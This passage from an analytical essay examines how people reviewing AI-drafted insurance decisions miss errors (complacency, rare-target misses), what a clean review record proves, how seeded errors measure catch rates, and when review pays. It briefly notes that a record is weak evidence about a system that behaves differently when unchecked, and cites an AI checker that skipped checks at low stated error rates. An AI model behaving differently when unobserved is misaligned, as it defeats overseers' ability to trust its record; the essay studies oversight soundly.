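Suppose the insurer's clerks read everything carefully for a few months, log each mistake by type, and find, as in the earlier example, that 40 of the 50 mistakes are in the complicated fifth of the claims. They could then read only the 2,000 drafts for those claims, which would take about 133 hours instead of 670. If they notice 60% of errors in both kinds of claim, they would find 24 mistakes a month instead of 30, or four-fifths as many in a fifth of the time. An insurer that cut reading to a fifth without first keeping such a log would not know which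 fifth to read. An update to the AI may move the mistakes elsewhere, so the clerks would still need to sample the simple claims.

Careful review also maintains the ability to review. In the diagram by Agarwal and colleagues, shallow review slows the growth of reviewers' skill and leaves them with less understanding of the software, and both make later reviews worse. If that is right, a team that skims for a year can't become thorough again just by deciding to when something breaks. This loop is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Careful review takes time now, while the savings come later and may go to another team, so I expect managers to underinvest in it even if they accept the argument.

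### What the principle would have to predict

A sceptic could say that the principle fits anything a clerk does. Skimming a draft counts as trading thoroughness for efficiency, whether all goes well or the claimant loses a treatment, and reading every page counts as choosing thoroughness. Reiman and Rollenhagen make a related complaint about safety theories in general, which can survive an accident because people explain it afterwards as fitting the theory. Patient Safety Solutions called the principle "a great concept looking for a useful application", though it expected the principle to be useful in designing new procedures. Hounsgaard reports that six years of using the rules helped her predict how the results of people's work would vary, but she gives no comparison with predictions made without them.

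I think the objection succeeds against the principle as a general description, but Hollnagel's claim about demand is more specific and could turn out false. If people cut thoroughness until they meet the target, then doubling the insurer's drafts with the same staff should shorten the time per draft, and halving them should lengthen it again. If clerks still spend ninety seconds per draft with hours to spare, work pressure isn't keeping them at that speed, and automation complacency becomes the better explanation.

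The rules of thumb are testable too. The insurer could randomly give clerks either a tidy or a clumsy version of the same wrong drafts and see whether they catch fewer of the tidy ones. It could also tell half the clerks that an auditor will read every decision after them. If neither change affects the catch rate, "it looks fine" and "someone else will check" are not causing the clerks to miss errors. Even if all the predictions hold, they give only the direction of the effects. How much checking to keep depends on its cost and the loss it can be expected to prevent.

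A test of the principle would also have to measure demand separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. On GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged AI-agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, just as developers were complaining about volume. A defender of the principle could reply that projects had started to demand more safety. That would be a fair explanation if the projects that tightened their review rules were the ones where review increased, but it would be circular if the only sign of higher demand is the extra review.

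## Why people catch fewer errors when a system is usually right

Even if the insurer's clerks had ten minutes for each draft and no target to meet, they would probably miss some errors they would catch if the AI were wrong more often. Psychologists offer at least four explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

A clerk reviewing AI-drafted decisions on insurance claims shows automation complacency when she checks less than she should, for example when she stops opening claimants' files because the drafts have always matched them. She shows automation bias when she follows the AI's recommendation instead of looking for evidence herself. She might open the file, feel unsure whether the policy covers a knee brace, and refuse the claim because the draft does. Automation bias requires a recommendation, but people can also be complacent about a system that makes none, such as an alarm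 that should sound when a pump fails.

People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called loss of vigilance. Researchers used to blame boredom, but Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated such tasks as mentally demanding as well as tedious. A clerk may therefore miss more errors late in a shift because watching for them is tiring.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, even when people are trying to find them. It doesn't require automation, so clerks checking an excellent colleague's work could experience it too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes it from loss of vigilance by how long the evidence stays available. In vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, while a radiologist can look at a scan for as long as she chooses, as a clerk can with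 a draft.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What the insurer could try |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The clerk checks less than the AI's error rate warrants | Take away her other tasks |
| Automation bias | The clerk lets the AI's decision replace her own | Have her decide before she sees the draft |
| Loss of vigilance | The clerk tires during the shift | Compare her first hour with her last |
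| Prevalence effect | The clerk looks, but misses errors because they are rare | Add wrong drafts and see whether she catches a larger share |

Time logs might also help separate the effects of long monitoring from those of rare targets. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich write in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* that long monitoring leads to more misses and slower reactions. But when targets are rare, people tend to end a fruitless search sooner.

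### The 1993 flight simulation

The suggestion to take away the clerk's other tasks comes from the experiment that first measured complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice when the routine missed one.

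The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. It stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

The constant condition included a consistently poor routine, so the comparison shows the effect of steadiness, not just of high quality. An AI that makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 drafts month after month is steady in this sense.

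Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was. Boredom therefore doesn't easily explain why people with several tasks miss failures, since those with only one thing to watch should have been the most bored. The result also shows that participants could see the failures when they looked. People with several tasks probably take attention away from the one that seems to be going well without them.

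At the insurer, a clerk who reviews drafts between phone calls should therefore be more at risk of missing errors than one who only reviews drafts. But the participants spent at most two hours with the simulator, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who does nothing but review drafts for a year.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains complacency and automation bias with one model of attention. A reliable system, a heavy workload and a trusting attitude all reduce the attention a person gives to the underlying evidence. Usually nothing bad follows, which strengthens the habit, though a noticeable failure weakens it. Attention can also drop while the person's eyes stay on the right part of the screen, so a clerk might scroll through a claimant's file without taking in the doctor's letter. Parasuraman and Manzey found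 both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

### Missing what is rare

Clerks who give each draft their full attention may still miss a mistake that occurs once in 200 drafts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that rarity leads to "disturbingly inaccurate performance", a concern in searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the proportion of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

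Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which draws on Wolfe and colleagues among others. Only 0.5% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, which is close to the rate of breast cancer among women screened in North America. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts that rate at 0.3% to 0.4%.

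A particular kind of mistake can be much rarer than mistakes overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the insurer's 50 mistakes were of ten kinds, with five of each, each kind would appear in 0.05% of drafts.

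When targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before they report one and to give up sooner when they haven't found one, according to Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some circumstances people get used to the motion of giving one answer and report "absent" too quickly. A clerk who has pressed "release" 199 times in a row could also press it too quickly the next time.

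Telling clerks to try harder would probably not help much. A researcher writing in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments in which researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also made people report more targets that weren't there.

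The effect does not appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards. At the insurer, the effect might therefore be small for a misquoted clause and large for an overlooked letter. This is an inference, because these experiments tested people searching images, while a clerk compares a draft with a file.

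### When looking less is the right choice

Anyone who calls a clerk complacent assumes they know how often she should check. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that the word is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

A person monitoring several things has to divide her time among them. She should look most often at those that change quickly or would do the most harm if she missed a change, and seldom at a system that rarely fails. If that system fails between two looks, she will miss the failure even though she followed the best possible plan. Moray and Inagaki therefore hold that a miss alone can't show complacency. A researcher has to work out the best rate of looking and then show that the person looked less often than that.

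A clerk with time to open only 2,000 files should choose the complicated claims, which contain 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes. One of the other ten mistakes might cause a claimant to lose her treatment, and an investigator might then find that the clerk had released the draft without opening the file. The clerk would look complacent, but she could not have found more errors by spending her time differently.

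The 1993 experiment does not meet Moray and Inagaki's standard because it measured how many failures people detected but did not establish how often they should have checked. People whose routine kept changing had good reason to check it more often than people whose routine behaved the same way throughout. The difference in detection would therefore appear even if both groups were dividing their attention sensibly.

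A similar doubt applies to the prevalence effect, because it can be correct to demand stronger evidence when a target is rare. Suppose a mismatched date appears in 60% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones. If half of all drafts were wrong, a draft with a mismatched date would be wrong 92% of the time. But only 50 of the insurer's 10,000 drafts are wrong, so the mismatch appears in 30 wrong drafts and about 500 correct ones, and a draft that has it is wrong less than 6% of the time. A clerk who wants to be right as often as possible would therefore accept drafts despite the mismatch.

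Being right as often as possible is the wrong aim for the insurer, though. Opening the roughly 530 files with a mismatched date would take about 35 hours at four minutes each. If clerks recognized every wrong draft among them, they would catch 30 mistakes at a little over an hour each, compared with 22 hours per mistake when staff read everything. Ignoring the mismatch is reasonable only if a wrong decision is less bad than losing about an hour of a clerk's time. Clerks can't be expected to work that out unless someone tells them how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wasted check.

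### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran an experiment that measured both how hard recruiters worked and how well they did. He had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, he randomly assigned them either no AI or an AI that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told them which they had. Recruiters with better AI worked faster and left more of the decision to it. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent longer on each application and did better than those with the 85% accurate AI.

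The recruiters with the 85% accurate AI started from better recommendations, so with equal effort they should have done at least as well as the others. They made less effort and were less accurate as a result. They also saved time, so the result doesn't show that they chose badly from their own point of view. An employer who cares more about hiring the right engineer than about saving a few minutes of a recruiter's time would think they chose badly.

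To see how large the difference in effort has to be, suppose recruiters never overrule a correct recommendation. In 100 decisions, the 85% AI makes 15 mistakes. If recruiters correct three, 12 remain. The 75% AI makes 25 mistakes, so its recruiters have to correct at least 14, or 56%, to do better. To do better than recruiters using the 99% AI, they would have to correct all 25, even if the other group followed every recommendation.

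By the same arithmetic, inattention can do only limited damage at the insurer. At present, 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes get past the clerks. If an update cut the AI's mistakes to 15, fewer would get through than now, even if the clerks caught none. But if the update cut the mistakes only to 40 and the clerks came to notice only 40% of them, 24 would get through, more than now.

Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is good. Kunz and Le, summarizing their 2026 paper *When Humans Stop Thinking*, conclude that what they call AI complacency comes mainly from a lack of accountability for monitoring. They ran six experiments with over 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers. They define AI complacency as intentionally skipping the validation of AI-generated content. This differs from the usual definition, because skipping a check on purpose can be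 sensible.

Two of their other findings fit the older research. The lack of accountability mattered more when the work was demanding and people had several tasks to do at once, as participants did in the 1993 simulation. People were also less willing to check when their tasks depended on one another, like the clerks who each relax because a colleague will read the same draft.

Kunz and Le recommend holding people accountable for outcomes, since people accountable only for following a procedure can complete every step and still miss an error. This would be difficult at the insurer because most missed errors are never discovered, so clerks would mostly be held accountable for the few that claimants appeal.

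### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned at the start, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The researchers controlled when the agent made mistakes so they could see how people's checking changed after a success or a failure. Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made automated checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing in the code, they could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

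In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five other tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognize what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

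Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the defect. A high rating is not foolish in itself, because participants missed silent defects in only about a fifth of all the tasks. But confidence hardly varied with success, which is more worrying. In the first round it averaged 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. A supervisor who asked clerks how sure they were would learn very little about which drafts to check again.

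When a silent defect came in the task right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully and that a single success can undo this.

The evidence for this is weak, as they acknowledge. Only six people had a correct task in between, and most of them contributed two results. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, though the difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for this.

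If the extra care had simply worn off, the share of silent defects that participants fixed should have fallen from 50% to about 39%, the rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round. It fell to 9.1% instead. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or some of the drop comes from chance, the tasks or the six participants.

The experiment also does not meet Moray and Inagaki's standard. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more, which is reasonable in a laboratory. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants saw wrong code that passed its checks rather than a long run of correct work.

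Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones and understood the results more often. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but the researchers had also shown them between rounds how their first three solutions turned out. One participant who had expected to pass all three said that learning of a failure made them check more thoroughly. The insurer's clerks, by contrast, rarely find out about the errors they missed.

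## What a record of correct outputs proves

Suppose the insurer starts using its AI system for dental claims too. Clerks read the first 3,000 drafts without finding a mistake, and the manager would like to stop the reviews. The clean run rules out high error rates, and a short calculation shows how high, but it doesn't prove that the AI never gets a dental claim wrong.

### The rule of three

If a fraction e of dental drafts is wrong, the chance that one draft is right is 1 − e. The chance that n independent drafts are all right is (1 − e)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for e:

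(1 − e)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

e ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e when e is small. For 3,000 drafts the limit is 0.1%. If the AI got more than one dental draft in 1,000 wrong, clerks who notice every mistake would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none in the 3,000.

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who can mistake a complication rate of zero for proof of safety. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 6%.

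The insurer's clerks notice only a fraction c of the wrong drafts they read, so a draft leads to a recorded error with probability e × c. The clean run therefore limits e × c to 3/n, which limits e to 3/(n × c).

| Catch rate (c) | Error rate limit after 3,000 clean reviews | Errors this allows in the next 10,000 drafts | Clean reviews needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 3,000 |
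| 60% | 0.17% | 17 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 0.33% | 33 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 30,000 |

If the clerks approve drafts unread, c is zero and no number of clean reviews limits the error rate.

More elaborate guarantees can depend on c in the same way. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for choosing which AI decisions to audit so that only a set fraction of errors escape auditing. The method makes no assumptions about how errors are distributed, but it assumes that auditors correct every error they examine. If 10% of errors escape auditing and auditors catch 60% of the rest, 46% of all errors get through.

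### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

We can't infer c from the clean log, because careless clerks would produce a clean log too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on an automated monitor that watched a live AI agent for 12 days and raised no alerts. With no alerts, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be zero divided by zero, so the study's rules, fixed in advance, barred reporting it.

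Measuring c requires knowing in advance which drafts are wrong. The insurer could place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the drafts and withdraw them before any decision goes out. If clerks find 60 of 100 seeded errors, c is about 60%. With only 100 seeded errors, the true figure could easily be between 50% and 70%, so a cautious manager would use 50% and claim a limit of 0.2% for the dental drafts.

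Many airports already do something similar. Software inserts stored X-ray images of knives, guns and bombs into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. The software records the share of fake threats that each screener finds. The EU requires extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold.

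Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 per screener, scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication, but they advise at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, before a score has consequences for anyone. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 fake threats per screener, by the formula they use.

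The scores also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This was uncertain beforehand, because screeners in an earlier study had thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. An insurer's seeds could also be unrealistic. Clerks might easily spot a planted refusal with the wrong policy number and still miss the AI's real mistakes.

The planted mistakes also need to differ from one another. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested AI code review with planted defects and found a result that disappeared once the analysis accounted for clusters of related cases. If the insurer copies each of ten mistakes into ten drafts, it has closer to ten tests than a hundred.

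Seeding can also change the catch rate it measures. Airports use fake threats partly to counter the prevalence effect. If the insurer measures c while 3% of drafts contain a seeded error and then stops seeding, c will probably fall. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a related effect in an AI model that checked AI-drafted financial figures. When truthfully told that 2% of the figures were wrong, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and it checked more when the stated rate was higher. Its instructions put a price on each check and each missed error, and at those prices checking every figure was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% were wrong. In all 20 reviews where the model looked up the evidence against a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors because it didn't look up the evidence.

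Some assessments simply assume a success rate for human review. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether AI agents are reliable enough for companies to use, states the rate it assumes and recalculates the results with others. Changing the rate changes how much review the agents need and can change whether they qualify, even though the evidence about the agents is the same. With a reliability target of 76%, an agent that passes every case to a person qualifies whenever people are assumed to succeed at least 76% of the time.

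### Rare and serious errors

Suppose one dental draft in 5,000 refuses urgent treatment for an infection that could spread. Clerks who notice every mistake still have a chance of (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 13.5%, of reading 10,000 drafts without finding one. If they notice 60% of these refusals, the chance of an error-free log rises to 30%. If the AI makes the mistake by overlooking a note from the dentist, and clerks notice only 10% of such mistakes, the chance is 82%.

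If reviewers catch every instance of this error, the insurer needs 15,000 clean reviews to show with 95% confidence that it is rarer than one in 5,000. If they catch 10%, it needs 150,000. The rule of three counts all errors equally, so a limit of 0.1% on all errors may be reassuring about overpaid check-ups but nearly useless for wrongly refused emergencies.

Mao (2026) ran into this problem in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, a small experiment on how AI models explain tool failures. At the three lowest failure rates, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the main run produced no failures in any of its 90 sets of trials. Mao could force the failures in a second run because Mao had programmed them, but the insurer doesn't know which rare errors its AI can make.

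*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To have a reasonable chance of showing that they are 20% safer, the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

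The same 100 cars would need to drive only about a month without a crash, or 1.6 million miles, to show that they match human drivers' rate of reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggests that crashes may be the more important measure, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths when cars crash. This reasoning holds if self-driving cars crash in roughly the ways people do. It is weaker for claims, because misquoting a clause is not a milder form of refusing an emergency claim, so a low rate of one is little evidence about the other.

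Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) considers even stricter requirements, such as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. It describes an observer who starts with no idea how often a program fails and then watches it run without failure for a time t₀. For this observer, the chance that the program runs without failure for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

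By the same reasoning, the dental log has an even chance of staying clean for the next 3,000 drafts and a 23% chance of staying clean for the next 10,000, if the clerks keep checking as they do now.

Correcting errors as they turn up doesn't solve this. Faults that often cause errors are found and fixed early, so the remaining faults cause errors less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to prove such extreme reliability. UK nuclear industry guidelines at the time took this approach by ruling out any assumption that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The insurer could likewise require a dentist to decide every refusal of urgent treatment, however good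 the AI's record is.

### What a long record justifies

A clean record is good evidence against common errors. If one dental draft in 300 were wrong and clerks noticed 60% of the mistakes, the chance of their finding none in 3,000 reviews would be about one in 400. The manager can reasonably stop paying people to look for errors that common, and if a typical dental mistake costs little, that may justify ending review for most of the drafts.

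An organization can also set a standard for its record in advance. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a pilot in which experts evaluate answers that an AI system would have released. The organization chooses a maximum error rate and an acceptable risk of picking a release rule that exceeds it. Among the rules that pass, it uses the one that releases the most answers without human review. The guarantee on the error rate depends on the experts judging correctly and on later cases resembling those in the pilot.

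Insurers usually know something about an AI system before its first dental draft, and Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the record. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask an assessor for only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and their method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. With that starting belief, the required 275 million miles fall to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million.

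The same calculation works for the dental drafts. If the manager is 90% confident, before any review, that the AI gets at most one draft in 10,000 wrong, about 830 clean reviews by perfect reviewers would make the manager 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The rule of three gives 3,000. A manager who started at 10% confidence would need about 5,700.

Most of the saving comes from the starting belief, so the manager needs good grounds for it. Tests before release might provide them, as might a simple separate program that blocks any refusal that cites no policy clause. The clean record can't, because the manager would be counting the same 3,000 drafts twice. If the manager's only starting belief is about a rate of one error in 10,000, this method can never support a claim of a lower rate, however many clean reviews follow.

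If errors have occurred, it helps to know what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that an assessor who knows only that two failures happened has to consider every possible mix of failure types and accept the lowest confidence that any mix gives. The insurer can avoid this if clerks record the type of each mistake when they correct it.

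Being too cautious can also be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. If perfect reviewers found no errors in 3,000 drafts, a manager who used the 0.1% limit would plan for ten errors in the next 10,000. Someone who started by assuming every error rate was equally likely would expect about three, and another standard way of representing ignorance gives fewer than two. With no errors in the data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, so Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever real information is available.

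### When the cases or the model change

All these calculations assume that each draft is an independent test with the same chance of error. Suppose the 3,000 dental drafts came in 100 batches of 30 nearly identical claims, and the AI gets a whole batch right or wrong. The insurer then has only 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a perfect run may mean only that the cases were easy or that the checker misses failures. A few scattered failures can help, because very strongly correlated cases would all have succeeded or all have failed.

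The error rate can also change when the mix of claims changes. If the first 3,000 claims were mostly check-ups and the insurer then starts covering implants, the record contains little evidence about implants. A clean record covers only what the system did while people were checking it, so it is weak evidence about any system that behaves differently when unchecked.

AI systems themselves also change. If the supplier replaces the model behind the dental drafts, all 3,000 clean reviews are of the old model's work. Suppose the supplier's last ten updates caused no trouble. If the insurer started with no idea how likely an update was to cause trouble, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use for repeated successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next update an 11/12 chance of being fine. A one-in-twelve chance of trouble is high for a change that nobody plans to check, and Littlewood and Strigini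 consider the formula's assumptions optimistic.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say that assessors often either keep the whole record after a change or throw it away. The paper instead calculates partial credit for a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer. In its example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can replace about 120 summer scenarios with 1,000 failure-free winter ones. The calculation assumes that the car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves updates to later work.

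Zhao and colleagues consider an update to a car whose old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% confident, about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The new version can need more because the assessor had strong grounds for believing in the old version's design, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The old version's miles can't remove that doubt. An extremely long record for the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs, because any difference between them is then more likely to be for the worse.

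The insurer has an advantage over a car maker because it can run old claims through a new model. If the new model redrafts the same 3,000 dental decisions, clerks need to read only the drafts that differ from the old ones. They would still miss any mistake that both models made on the same claim, and any new error that the old claims don't trigger.

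## How much checking pays, and rules that restore it after a defect

To tell whether review is worth its cost, the insurer's manager would need four numbers: the share of drafts the AI gets wrong (0.5%), the share of those that clerks notice (60%), the loss from an escaped error (L), and the cost of a review (k).

A review prevents a loss only if the draft is wrong, which has probability e, and the clerk notices, which has probability c. On average it saves e × c × L, so it pays when

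e × c × L > k

If an escaped error costs $2,000 and a review costs $10 in staff time and overheads, each review prevents an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $6 in losses. The insurer spends $100,000 a month on review to prevent $60,000 in losses, so it would be better off releasing the drafts unread.

But one escaped error in a hundred might cost $1 million, for example because a wrongly refused scan delays a cancer diagnosis. If the other 99 still cost $2,000 each, the mean loss per escaped error is 0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,980. Each review then saves about $36, so reading every draft is clearly worthwhile.

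The insurer may not know which of these situations it is in. With 20 escaped errors a month, it has a 55% chance of going three months without a million-dollar one. If it does, every error that anyone traces in those months costs about $2,000, so review appears to lose money in the manager's own figures.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the insurer wrongly refuses to cover a scan, and the claimant pays for it and never appeals, the insurer loses nothing. If L leaves out claimants' losses, the insurer will stop reviewing refusals too early.

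*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a simpler version of the rule, known as the cost-loss model, in which a person reviews an answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review prevents. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review and notes that reviewers can introduce new ones. If the clerks also turned one correct draft in 1,000 into a wrong one, each review would save $4 instead of $6.

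According to the same paper, no single threshold suits every case when costs and reviewers' effectiveness differ. The insurer's error rates differ too, since complicated claims make up a fifth of its drafts but contain 40 of the 50 mistakes. The table assumes that clerks notice 60% of every kind of mistake and that the million-dollar errors are spread evenly among the mistakes.

| Drafts | Error rate | Saving per review if L = $2,000 | Saving per review if L = $11,980 |
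|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | $6 | $36 |
| Complicated claims | 2% | $24 | $144 |
| Simple claims | 0.125% | $1.50 | $9 |

At $10 a review, the insurer should review the complicated claims and release the simple ones without review, even if some errors are very expensive. If each error costs $2,000, reviewing the complicated claims costs $20,000 a month and prevents $48,000 of losses.

The $9 for simple claims is so close to $10 that a small error in the estimate could change the decision. The $36 is also uncertain. If clerks noticed only 10% of the million-dollar mistakes, each review of an average draft would save about $11, barely more than it costs.

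### When careless review seems to justify less review

With an average loss of $11,980, carelessness that lowers the catch rate from 60% to 30% cuts the saving per review from $36 to $18. If the catch rate falls below about 17%, the saving is less than $10, and a manager who applies the rule using the clerks' actual catch rate will stop the reviews.

She would have compared poor review with no review, without considering better review. Raising the catch rate from 30% back to 60% is worth another $18 per draft, so the insurer could almost triple its spending on each review and still save money.

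A better AI can have a similar effect. Naito argues that, because of the prevalence effect, the cost of verifying AI output can rise as the output becomes more accurate. If the AI's error rate halved and the catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, the insurer's review cost per mistake caught would rise from about $3,300 to $10,000. Naito also warns against looking only at accuracy when volume is growing. If a review agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

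*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a cost-benefit decision that can be rational even for careful people when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. A clerk who skims saves four minutes, but the insurer bears the $2,000 loss from a missed error. The same work cites studies in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

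Lowering k can therefore help both the insurer and its clerks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than how often it makes errors. It recommends asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether people can trace its citations. If links in each draft to the exact policy clause and the page of the claimant's file cut a review from four minutes to one, its cost would fall to $2.50. A review that saves $6 would then be worth its cost, provided the clerks still noticed 60% of the errors and didn't simply trust the links.

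The insurer can also vary how long clerks spend on each draft. *Queue & AI* (2026) assumes that reviewers find the easiest errors first, so each further minute removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If four minutes catch 60% of errors, the first catches about 20% and the fourth about 10%. On a complicated claim with $2,000 at stake, the first minute saves about $8 and the sixth $2.60. A minute costs $2.50, so the clerk should spend six minutes on the claim. But each minute also delays the claims waiting behind it, and if a backlog raised the cost of a minute to $4, she should stop after four. On a simple claim, the first minute saves only about 50 cents, which is less than it costs.

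### Why some sampling stays worthwhile

The manager can apply the rule only if she knows e, and she learns e mainly from reviews. Suppose errors cost $2,000 each and she stops review because it saves only $6 a draft. The supplier then replaces the model and the error rate rises to 5%, but without reviews she has no new figure for e. A review would now save $60, so leaving the drafts unread costs the insurer a net $50 on each, or $500,000 a month.

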